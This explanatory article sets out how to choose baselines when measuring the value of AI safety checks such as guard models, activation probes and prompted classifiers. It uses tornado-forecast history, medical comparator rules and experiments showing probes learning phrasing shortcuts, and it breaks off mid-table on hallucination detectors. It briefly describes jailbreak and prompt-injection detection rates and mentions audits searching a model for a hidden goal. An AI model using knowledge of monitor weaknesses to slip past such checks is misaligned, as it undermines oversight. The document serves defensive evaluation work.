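# Choosing baselines for measuring the added value of AI safety checks

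## What a baseline is and why the result depends on it

Companies that run AI systems for the public usually use safety checks, which are procedures that detect harmful requests, harmful answers or dangerous properties of the system itself. The deployer is whoever runs the system and picks the checks, and may be the company that built the model or one of its customers. To judge a check, the deployer has to compare it with a baseline, which can be another method or the situation without the check. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful requests adds a great deal if the deployer has no other protection, but almost nothing if a cheaper tool already catches the same requests.

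### The kinds of check

The most common design is the guard model, a language model trained to classify requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Llama Guard takes a prompt and a list of hazard categories and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, plus the categories the text violates. Later guard models follow the same design. Alibaba trained one of them, Qwen3Guard, on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper on the safety of reasoning models.

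A prompted classifier needs no special training, because the deployer asks a general language model in plain words whether a text is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with a prompted classifier that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a fixed detection prompt. Probes are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model being guarded (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The guarded model produces those activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. The paper's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

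Evaluations and audits examine the whole system, often before release. In an evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its responses. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes safety tests on two models that label content according to a written policy. The baseline was the general gpt-oss models from which OpenAI had made those two. An audit is more open-ended. An outside team might spend three weeks with an unreleased model and its training records, looking for a hidden goal that no standard test would reveal.

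### Error rates on one table

Suppose a check reads 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, also 1% here. People who review the flagged cases will also care about precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or 45%. Precision changes with the base rate even if the check stays the same. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were harmful, the same detection and false positive rates would give about 108 flagged cases, of which 8, or about 7%, would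 be harmful.

The base rate in turn depends on what counts as harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models, and at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Two deployers with identical traffic could therefore report base rates that differ more than tenfold if one counted malicious prompts and the other counted harmful responses. Guard models trained on prompts, or on other definitions of harm, reached a precision of at most 0.50 on these pairs when used unchanged.

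Most checks produce a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. This threshold, called the operating point, determines both the detection rate and the false positive rate. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, one probe caught 69.7% of directly harmful requests and flagged 6.8% of benign ones at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.9, those rates fell to 64.7% and 3.7%. Which threshold is better depends on how serious a false alarm is.

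The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a check's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a perfect check runs up the left edge and along the top. Researchers often report the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect check. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area summarizes all thresholds, but no deployer runs a check at all of them at once. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding an instruction to classify the input improved how well probes ranked malicious inputs above benign ones. Most of that gain remained when the instruction named no criterion, only the options A and B. Naming the real criterion also raised precision at low false positive rates, where deployers operate. Comparing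 only the area under the curve would have missed most of this second gain.

### Four comparisons under one name

Papers tend to put everything they compare against in one list of "baselines". For example, *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which proposes a model that attaches advice to risky requests, lists two prompted general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, alongside four guard models. Grouping baselines this way merges several questions that have different answers.

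The simplest baseline is a trivial predictor, a rule that ignores the content, such as always answering "harmless". Comparing with it shows whether a good score depends on the content. The choice of trivial predictor also affects the result. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examines algorithms that infer people's mood from phone data. One trivial rule guesses the population's usual mood for everybody, and another guesses each person's own usual mood. Both are useless to a doctor. But the second can account for over 80% of the variance in some mood measures, so an algorithm that has learned only who is generally cheerful will beat the first rule by a wide margin and tie with the second. About 77% of the studies reviewed in the paper made the easier comparison, with the first rule.

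A simple baseline uses only surface features of the content, such as word counts or text length. If it scores about as well as the elaborate method, then either the task is easy or the test data contain superficial clues to the answer. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write simple competitors to published deep learning methods on 36 scientific prediction tasks. The median competitor closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published method, and on 12 tasks the competitors did as well or better. Some of them were not very simple, since the main limits were a time limit, ordinary processors and no pretrained weights, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library. None of the tasks came from AI safety. Still, the source studies appeared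 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and their sister journals, which suggests that peer review does not reliably catch cases where an elaborate method adds little over a simple one.

Researchers mostly want to know how a method compares with its best rival, because that shows whether the field has advanced. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, compares a classifier of 0.3 billion parameters with guard models of 7 to 27 billion. Which method does better can depend on the type of case. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of directly harmful requests and flagged 3.0% of benign ones, while a probe at its stricter threshold caught 64.7% and flagged 3.7%. But the probe did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training. It caught 59.5% of them, compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard.

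A deployer, by contrast, wants to know what would change if they adopted the check. The baseline for that question is the deployer's alternative, meaning whatever they would realistically do without the check. Identifying it takes some care, and the next section covers how. The alternative need not be the best rival. *Distillation Recipe* points out that current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need graphics processors to run at a usable speed. For a deployer with only ordinary processors, Llama Guard may therefore be the strongest rival but not a practical alternative. If that deployer would otherwise use a keyword list, a check that performs worse than Llama Guard could still add a lot of value.

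The opposite mix-up is also possible. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests new detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. It also tests an off-the-shelf scanner from the LLM Guard toolkit, which was deliberately not retrained on the paper's data. This would be unfair as a comparison of methods, because the new detectors were trained on that data. But the scanner's results show roughly what a deployer would get by installing an existing tool, and the paper labels it a practical reference for this reason.

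Ablations often appear in the same tables but don't answer any of these questions. In an ablation, researchers remove a component from their own method and measure how much worse it gets, so the baseline is the method itself minus a part. For example, *GLiGuard* combines several predictions into its verdict, including the category of harm and the type of jailbreak, and its appendix measures what each contributes. A method can still be no better than counting words even if every part of it helps. Ellington and colleagues also distinguish between ablations, simple baselines and state-of-the-art comparisons. They don't include the deployer's alternative, which is understandable in a paper about scientific prediction but more of a problem when someone has to decide whether to switch a product on.

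### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists argued about baselines in 1884. Between March and May of that year, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996) pooled the results in *The Finley Affair*. Of 2,803 forecasts, 28 were hits (he forecast a tornado and one came), 72 were false alarms, 23 were misses and 2,680 were correct negatives. Ebert and Milne (2022) give the same counts in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time.

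Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%.

The constant forecast is right whenever there is no tornado. Compared with it, Finley was wrong on the 72 occasions when he raised a false alarm and right on the 28 when he correctly forecast a tornado, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts overall. In general, a check is more accurate than "always harmless" only if its correct flags outnumber its false ones, and when harmful cases are rare, even a rather good check fails that test. The invented check above, with 80 correct flags and 99 false ones, has an accuracy of 98.81%, against 99.00% for "always harmless".

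Finley did have skill. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a detection rate of 55%, at a false positive rate of 2.6%, and Ebert and Milne calculate that he had about 15 times as many hits as expected by chance. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts an easy "no" on a calm day the same as a correctly predicted tornado, and the easy cases far outnumber the rest. It also counts a missed tornado the same as a false alarm, although the miss is usually far more serious, so a forecaster can score better by never issuing a warning. Gilbert's constant forecast is therefore better read as a refutation of accuracy than of Finley. Forecasting "no tornado" every day was also, in effect, the existing service in a district with no other source of warnings. Whether 28 correct warnings justified 72 false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a later section accounts for using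 a quantity called net benefit.

### The skill score

Forecasters responded by building the baseline into the score. The general form, as JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, sets it out, is:

skill score = (score − reference) / (perfect score − reference)

A value of 1 means perfection, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means that the reference did better. With accuracy as the score, Finley's forecasts come out like this:

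| Reference | Correct forecasts out of 2,803 | Finley's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin each time | 1,401.5 (expected) | +0.93 |
| 100 tornado forecasts placed at random | 2,655.6 (expected) | +0.36 |
| Always "no tornado" | 2,752 | −0.86 |

The last value is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −44/51. The forecasts are the same in every row, but Finley's result goes from nearly perfect to worse than the baseline. The middle row is a standard measure called the Heidke skill score, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reports the same 36% improvement over chance. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for forecasters, suggests that the measure may be popular partly because chance "is relatively easy to beat". JWGFVR also advise that random chance is usually not the best comparison, and suggest using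 the long-term average or the most recent observation instead.

The result depends on the score as well as the reference. Also in 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false positive rate from the detection rate. That gives Finley 0.523 and the constant forecast exactly 0, so the order reverses. Gilbert's corrected measure gives Finley 0.216, and one by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle gives 0.142. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature that suits rare and severe events. They concede that there is no consensus, and JWGFVR objects that Peirce's score depends too heavily on the detection rate when events are rare.

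The skill scores of the Gemini probes also depend on which present-day check is the baseline. Kramár and colleagues score each method by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A perfect method has zero error, so the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the baseline's. The probe they selected had a test error of 2.64%. Its skill is +0.57 against the linear probe, an older and simpler design (6.18% error), +0.29 against a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%), and −0.29 against the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%). The error bars are wide enough that the last score could be positive. The probe also costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, which these scores don't take into account. A deployer who would otherwise have sent every request to Flash may lose a little accuracy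 but saves a lot of money. One who would otherwise have run the linear probe cuts the error by more than half.

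## Finding out what the deployer would otherwise do

A deployer has to know what it would otherwise run before it can use results like those for the Gemini probe. Finding out takes five steps, only one of which involves running software.

### The procedure

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, 2,302 people each talked to GPT-4o for about 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Some of the advice could have been harmful, so the researchers wanted a check on it.

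The procedure starts with naming the decision and who makes it. The researchers ran the chatbot, so they were the deployer, and they had to decide what should screen each reply before a participant saw it. They chose a classifier to block harmful replies and GPT-4o to write replacements. A deployer who only wants to review suspicious conversations the next morning faces a different decision, because a slow check or a human reader would also work. It also matters who decides within an organisation. If a product team can add a filter but can't retrain the model, retraining isn't one of its alternatives, even if the company could do it.

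Next, the deployer lists the safeguards already running, which should include the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. People easily forget this training because nobody installed it separately. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tools that block jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the tool and the model's safety training. It therefore measures separately how many attacks pass the tool and how many end in a harmful answer from the whole system. A tool could stop half of all attacks without changing the number of harmful answers, if the model would have refused that half anyway. In the advice trial, the existing safeguards were GPT-4o's training and a system prompt (instructions the deployer places before every conversation). The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution.

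The deployer then lists what else it could do and rules out whatever it can't. Budget and delay are the obvious limits. Wang and colleagues measure delay as the difference in average response time with and without the tool, and complain that evaluations often overlook such drawbacks. A shortage of labelled data rules out training a classifier. The researchers in the advice trial had plenty of labels, because licensed clinicians, career coaches and counsellors had graded about 6,700 replies for harm, and 6,274 were left after the team removed those on which graders disagreed too much. Privacy rules can exclude outside services. The advice trial kept chat logs only in the researchers' own secure storage, and a deployer with the same rule couldn't use a moderation service that keeps copies of what it reads. Probes need the model's activations, so in practice the deployer must have the model's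 weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

If several options remain, the strongest becomes the baseline. To find it, the deployer runs them all on validation data, which are labelled cases set aside for such choices and kept out of both training and the final test. Luettgau and colleagues tried Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters as a prompted classifier, and it distinguished safe from harmful advice with 77% accuracy. After further training on the experts' grades, it reached 96%. But GPT-4o reached 93% as a prompted classifier, and the team was already paying for GPT-4o to hold the conversations. The training therefore added 19 percentage points over prompting the same model, but only 3 over sending each reply back to GPT-4o with a question. These figures probably overstate the accuracy of all three options, because the test left out the middle grade of harm.

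Finally, the deployer records the result, the date, the exact versions and the alternatives it rejected. Luettgau and colleagues specify that their July 2025 trial used the version of GPT-4o released on 13 May 2024, so readers can see that the model was already over a year old. Without such details, nobody can tell when a comparison has gone out of date. A check that beat every feasible alternative last year may lose to this year's general model with a two-line prompt, even if the original test was sound. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of consensus recommendations for stroke research, similarly asks investigators to describe both the planned comparison treatment and the one patients actually received, along with the local system of care.

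### Three deployers

Suppose three deployers are considering the same probe, which detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The invented profiles below show how the steps lead to different baselines.

| | Frontier developer | Small firm using an API | Host of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running | Refusal training, an older probe, account bans | The provider's refusal training and filters, a short system prompt | Whatever refusal training each model came with |
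| Labelled data | Plenty, from its own traffic | Almost none | Some, spread over many models |
| Access to activations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tightest limit | Cost per request | Staff time | Number of models to cover |
| Alternative to the probe | The older probe, or a prompted classifier on part of the traffic | None, as it can't run the probe | One guard model for all its models |

The frontier developer trains its own models and serves them to millions of people. It could run a prompted classifier, which may well be more accurate than the probe on a single request but can catch fewer attacks overall if the budget doesn't cover every request. If the classifier catches 90% of attacks but runs on only a random 1% of requests, it catches 0.9% of all attacks. A probe that detects 60% of attacks and costs almost nothing to run on every request then adds a great deal of protection. If the developer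 can afford to run the classifier on every request, the same probe may save money but add no protection.

The small firm sends its customers' questions to another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which returns text but not activations, so the firm can't run the probe. Its options are a safety instruction in the system prompt, a moderation service, a hosted guard model or a prompted classifier. Doing nothing more may also be reasonable for a firm whose chatbot answers questions about garden furniture. If the provider runs the probe, it becomes one of the safeguards already in place and leaves less for the firm's own check to catch.

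The host runs models that other people have released, and its customers choose among them. It can read the activations, but a probe learns the internal patterns of one model, so the host would have to train and test a separate probe for each. A guard model reads only text and can cover them all. Which is cheaper depends on whether most of the traffic goes to three popular models or is spread over three hundred. The host also can't count on a safety instruction, since its customers write the system prompts. (A website that only offers weights for download has no traffic to check, and the deployer is then whoever downloads them.)

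Public evidence on how common such arrangements are is patchy. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) reports that many application developers use moderation services, system prompts and other guardrails, but gives no figures for each. Google's use of probes in Gemini is one known case at the frontier. Luettgau and colleagues call their own filter non-standard and warn that their results don't show what happens when people use a model without one. Outside researchers should therefore ask the deployer what it would otherwise do. The answers will differ, as ordinary care does in medicine. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) notes that ordinary care for the same condition varies between patients, practitioners and clinics, and over time.

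### Rules for choosing a comparator

The procedure favours the strongest feasible alternative as the baseline. A new check could also be compared with no check at all, the deployer's current practice, the best method available anywhere, or the next cheapest option. People who evaluate medical treatments call this baseline the comparator, and they have long argued about how to choose it.

Comparing a check with no check is like running a trial in which the control group receives no treatment. It shows whether the check has any effect, and it suits early research. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019), the report of an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains that a strong comparator at this stage can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea before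 anyone has had time to improve it. Later, when clinics are deciding what to adopt, a weak comparator can lead them to adopt something useless.

A baseline of "no check" still needs a definition. It could mean a model with its refusal training and usual system prompt, or a model without either, and any new check looks better against the second. Trials of talking therapies have a similar problem, because they often put the control group on a waiting list. Freedland and colleagues cite pooled analyses for depression and social anxiety in which people on waiting lists improved less than people given no treatment or a placebo, though researchers had assumed a waiting list was equivalent to either. A therapy therefore looks better when it is compared with a waiting list.

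A placebo baseline serves a different purpose from a no-treatment baseline. A placebo resembles the treatment but lacks the supposedly active ingredient, so comparing the two helps to show why the treatment works. Researchers can build similar baselines for AI. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, the instruction that named only the options A and B was in effect a placebo. Such a comparison is useful to someone designing a probe, but less useful to a deployer, because nobody would install the placebo.

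Current practice, which doctors call usual care, is the natural comparator for a buyer. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to use, and its evaluations estimate effectiveness and value for money against established NHS practice. Its 2025 rules for health technology also allow "no activity" as a comparator if nothing is done at present. By that rule, a safety check should be compared with "no check" only where the deployer has none. *Early technology review*, an account of a panel that advises companies on their studies, describes how the panel had a company change its comparator to one closer to current practice. The trial as first planned would have produced results of no interest to health professionals or to those who pay for care.

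Using the best available method as the baseline, or an established treatment in a medical trial, protects the buyer from paying for something worse than what is already on the market. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US research funder, roughly agrees. Freedland and colleagues quote its advice to avoid usual care and non-use as comparators unless they are "legitimate and coherent clinical options". But a deployer may be unable to use the best method, as with Llama Guard when the deployer has only ordinary processors.

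The next-cheapest rule comes from health economics. Analysts rank the options by cost, drop any that cost more than another option and achieve less, and compare each of the rest with the one just below it in cost. The figures here are invented, and assume that the deployer receives 1,000 harmful requests a month and that all the checks raise the same number of false alarms.

| Option | Monthly cost | Harmful requests caught | Cost per catch, against no check | Cost per extra catch, against the next cheaper option |
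|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | $100 | 600 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Guard model | $1,000 | 780 | $1.28 | $5 |
| Large prompted model | $5,000 | 800 | $6.25 | $200 |

Compared with no check, the large model catches 800 harmful requests at $6.25 each. Compared with the guard model, which would have caught 780 of them, it catches only 20 more, at $200 each. That might still be worth paying for requests about weapons, but probably not for requests about swear words. The rule also raises a question about the advice trial, where a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 96% accuracy after training, the same as the one with 8 billion. Luettgau and colleagues chose the larger model as a good compromise between accuracy and hosting cost, but on these rounded figures the smaller one would have been as accurate for less money.

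The NIH panel responds to the dispute by arguing that a study's purpose should determine its comparator. In its model, investigators first place the trial within a programme of research and define its main question. They then pick the comparator that best answers this question, and only afterwards consider obstacles such as cost or ethics. If an obstacle is too great, they may adjust the comparator slightly or use another that still answers the question. Failing that, they should reconsider the question. Freedland and colleagues warn against swapping in a convenient comparator, because the trial then answers a different question from the one intended. Suppose a team wants to know whether its probe improves on prompted classifiers but can't afford to run one on its test data. If it compares the probe with a keyword list instead, it still won't know whether the probe improves on prompted classifiers.

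The panel agreed on all its major points, though it took no public comments and dealt only with behavioural treatments such as therapy and coaching. It discourages adding a second comparator because this requires more patients and money and makes the results harder to interpret. But a team comparing classifiers can run five of them on the same stored requests in an afternoon, so it has much less reason to report only one comparison. It can usually give the figures against no check, current practice and the strongest feasible alternative side by side.

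Companies submit evidence to NICE, but an independent committee decides which comparators are relevant. It considers established practice, the course of the illness without suitable treatment, existing guidance, and whether the comparator is itself good value, since a new product can seem like good value next to an overpriced old one. NICE also invites the makers of competing treatments to take part in the evaluation. AI deployers rarely have such a committee, so they should at least choose the comparator themselves rather than leave it to the vendor, who has an interest in a weak one.

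### When current practice is poor

Current practice is hardest to justify as a baseline when that practice is bad. Freedland and colleagues discuss family doctors who inconsistently follow a guideline for helping patients stop smoking. A trial of an additional programme could compare it with what the doctors normally do, or could first require all of them to follow the guideline. Using normal practice is closer to real life, but the guideline is probably harder to beat and shows whether the programme offers anything that the existing advice doesn't.

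Suppose a deployer's only protection is an old keyword list that catches 20% of attacks. A free moderation service would catch 60%, and a vendor offers a check that catches 70%. (These numbers are also invented.) The vendor can truthfully advertise a gain of 50 percentage points over current practice, but the free service would provide 40 of those points, so the deployer would be paying for the other 10.

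The keyword list is a poor baseline for deciding whether to buy the check, even if the deployer had planned to keep the list. The 50-point gain over the list is a correct prediction of what the purchase would change for a deployer who never looks at the alternatives. But a deployer who has carried out the procedure knows about the free service and can switch to it tomorrow. A deployer who is ready to pay for a check has also shown that it is ready to act, so if this check didn't exist, it would probably take the next best option.

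In other cases, knowing about a better practice wouldn't change what people do. The doctors may ignore the guideline because they have eight minutes per patient. The deployer may be unable to use the moderation service because its contracts forbid sending customers' messages to third parties. That makes the better practice infeasible, so the keyword list is the right baseline. The deployer should therefore ask what is stopping it from doing better. The better practice counts as its alternative if the deployer simply hadn't looked for it, but not if a real constraint rules it out.

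Medical researchers add the ethical objection that patients in the comparison group may receive care that everyone knows is inadequate. *Stakeholders’ views on the ethical challenges of pragmatic trials investigating pharmaceutical drugs* reports interviews in which people raised this concern, and in which someone from the drug industry also thought that a low-quality comparator made the results less informative. The ethical objection applies to live experiments, where some users would get a version of the product that the deployer knows is badly protected, but mostly not to tests on stored requests, which harm nobody.

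### The cheapest alternative: a safety instruction

Any deployer who controls the system prompt can add a sentence telling the model to avoid harmful content. This requires no labelled data, no extra model and very little computing power, so it belongs on almost every list of alternatives. The evidence on how well it works seems contradictory at first.

Vidgen and colleagues wrote 100 plainly dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, and gave them to 15 models with and without a safety instruction. The instruction, a short text from the company Mistral, told the model to answer with care and avoid harmful or unethical content. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 responses. On average, 25% of responses were unsafe without the instruction and 16% with it.

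The average combines very different results for different models. Wizard-Mega, an openly available model, went from 50% unsafe responses to 15%, and Zephyr-β from 36% to 17%. Dolly v2 got slightly worse, from 69% to 73%. Unsafe responses from the four commercial models fell from 13 to 3 out of 400, and Cohere's Command accounted for nine of the ten eliminated. Claude 2.1 gave no unsafe responses with or without the instruction. The instruction could only help models that gave unsafe responses without it and were able to follow it. The researchers didn't measure whether the instruction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the real benefit may be smaller than it looks.

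In the advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues tested a safety prompt on a newer model and found no detectable effect on the rate of harmful advice. Of the groups that discussed personal problems, half used a chatbot with a safety-oriented prompt that drew on structured forms of therapy, and half used one with a minimal safety prompt. The estimated effect was 0.22, in the direction of more harm, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.77. If this is a change in the logarithm of the rate, as is usual for the type of statistical model they used, the interval is compatible with a reduction in harmful advice of about a tenth at most.

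But the estimate rests on very few cases. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially contained harmful advice, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen such a message. If all 22 had been in the groups being compared, and the safety instruction had halved the number of participants affected, the split would have been about 15 to 7. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time, so even a halving might not have been distinguishable from chance. The prompt did make the chatbot give slightly less advice per message.

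Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited impact on how safe the advice is. Pareto, the contractor that recruited their experts, goes further in *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*, which reports 22 affected people under minimal prompting and about 22 under safety-focused prompting. But Luettgau and colleagues give 22 as the total for the whole sample, so Pareto's figures can't both be right.

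The two studies' results are compatible because the studies used different baselines and different requests. Vidgen and colleagues compared a safety instruction against having no system prompt, using only dangerous requests, and many of their models had little or no safety training. The advice trial compared a longer instruction with a shorter one, using ordinary people's questions and a model that already rarely gave harmful advice. A deployer in 2026 can't learn from either result what a safety instruction would do for its own model, but it could find out by testing one on a few hundred of its own requests, which would cost very little.

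Until a deployer has run that test, it should evaluate any proposed check with the instruction switched on. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of the unsafe replies that reach it. On Wizard-Mega without the instruction, it would stop 40 unsafe replies per 100 of these dangerous requests. With the instruction, only 15 replies would be unsafe, and the filter would stop 12 of them.

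## Simple baselines and what they reveal about the test data

Unlike a safety instruction, a word counter usually isn't a realistic alternative to a new check, since hardly any deployer in 2026 would protect a chatbot by counting words. Researchers should run one anyway, because its score helps them judge the test.

Suppose a probe scores 99% on a test and a word counter scores 97%. Whatever the probe picks up beyond vocabulary adds only two percentage points on this test. Perhaps harmful requests really do use different words from harmless ones, in which case the word counter would also work in deployment and the probe may be unnecessary. Or perhaps the researchers took the harmful requests from one source and the harmless ones from another with a different style. A classifier can then score well by recognising the source, but this shortcut stops working when requests come from somewhere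 else. Researchers can't tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right. They need data that somebody else collected, or texts altered to remove the harm but keep the style.

### Word counts against probes

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe used a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, to classify the activations at the end of a request. The researchers combined one public set of harmful requests with one set of harmless ones and held back 20% for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

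They then gave the same data to naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers. It counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and the harmless training texts. For a new text, it multiplies one ratio per word:

odds of harmful = (harmful texts / harmless texts in training) × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

A word's ratio is its frequency in the harmful texts divided by its frequency in the harmless ones. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent and ignores their order. Counting pairs or triples of words captures a little of that order.

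Suppose the training data has equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and the request is "How to make a bomb". If, to use invented ratios, "how" is 3 times as common in the harmful texts, "make" is twice as common, "bomb" is 20 times as common, and "to" and "a" are equally common in both, the odds that the request is harmful are 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 20, or 120 to 1.

Naive Bayes using single words and pairs of words reached between 84% and 100% accuracy, and most combinations exceeded 95%. The probes were better, but often by only a few points. The test therefore couldn't separate probes that recognise harm from probes that recognise phrasing. These results don't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, because two methods can reach the same answers in different ways.

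Accuracy collapsed when Wang and colleagues tested the probes on datasets they hadn't trained on. The harmless training texts came from a dataset called Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new test sets were Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful throughout. Here are three of the 14 probes, with the paper's accuracies converted into detection and false positive rates:

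| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly requests wrongly flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The first row shows the best result on both harmful sets. In 9 of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones, so flagging requests at random would have worked better.

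A likely explanation is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca can separate them by learning to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless, and it will then classify AdvBench's commands as harmless too. Wang and colleagues didn't test this exact explanation, but their next experiment is consistent with it.

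### From "bomb" to "bread"

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests to remove the harm but keep the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A check that recognises harm should flag the original and pass the rewrite.

A check using the invented word ratios could get this wrong. If "bread" is half as common in the harmful texts as in the harmless ones, the odds become 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 0.5, or 3 to 1, and naive Bayes still classifies the request as harmful. It associates "how" and "make" with harm because the harmful dataset happened to contain many instructions of that form.

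The real probes behaved similarly. Those trained on Gemma 3 4B with Alpaca and AdvBench correctly classified 99.0% of the original AdvBench requests but 24.4% of the rewritten ones. Since every rewritten request was meant to be harmless, the probes wrongly flagged about 76% of them. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests.

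Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the harmless rewrites, keeping the meaning but changing the sentence pattern. In the six cases they report, the share that the probes wrongly flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. Because the meaning was harmless both times, the change in wording must account for the drop. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in the XSTest dataset, which use alarming words innocently (e.g. "How to kill a Python process").

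For the rewriting, GPT-4o was told to use substitutes that sound or look like the original word, and one example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some of the test requests may therefore be odder than the bread example suggests. Paraphrasing also changes many features of the wording at once, which makes it hard to say which one the probes had learned.

The pattern held under the obvious variations. Reading the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem, and neither did replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network. Models with and without safety training gave similar results.

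These experiments covered simple probes trained on public English datasets, with at most 500 texts from each. They show that 98% accuracy on one of these mixed datasets is not evidence that a probe will protect a deployed system. They don't show that a model's activations lack information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models in plain words whether a request was harmful, accuracy on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench was between 96.5% and 100%. The models could evidently distinguish the requests, but the probes had learned something easier. Training data with many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones might well produce a better probe, and a later section covers probes trained for production.

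### Answer length and hallucinations

Similar problems affect detectors of hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are false. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared published detectors with a simple baseline, the length of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct.

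The table shows the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the three datasets, when the prompt included five example answers.

| Method | What it measures | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of the answer's words | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Uncertainty over ten answers | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings over ten answers | 0.773 | 0.732 |
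| Eigenscore | Consistency of activations over ten answers | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | Variety within the activations | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length | Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length | Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
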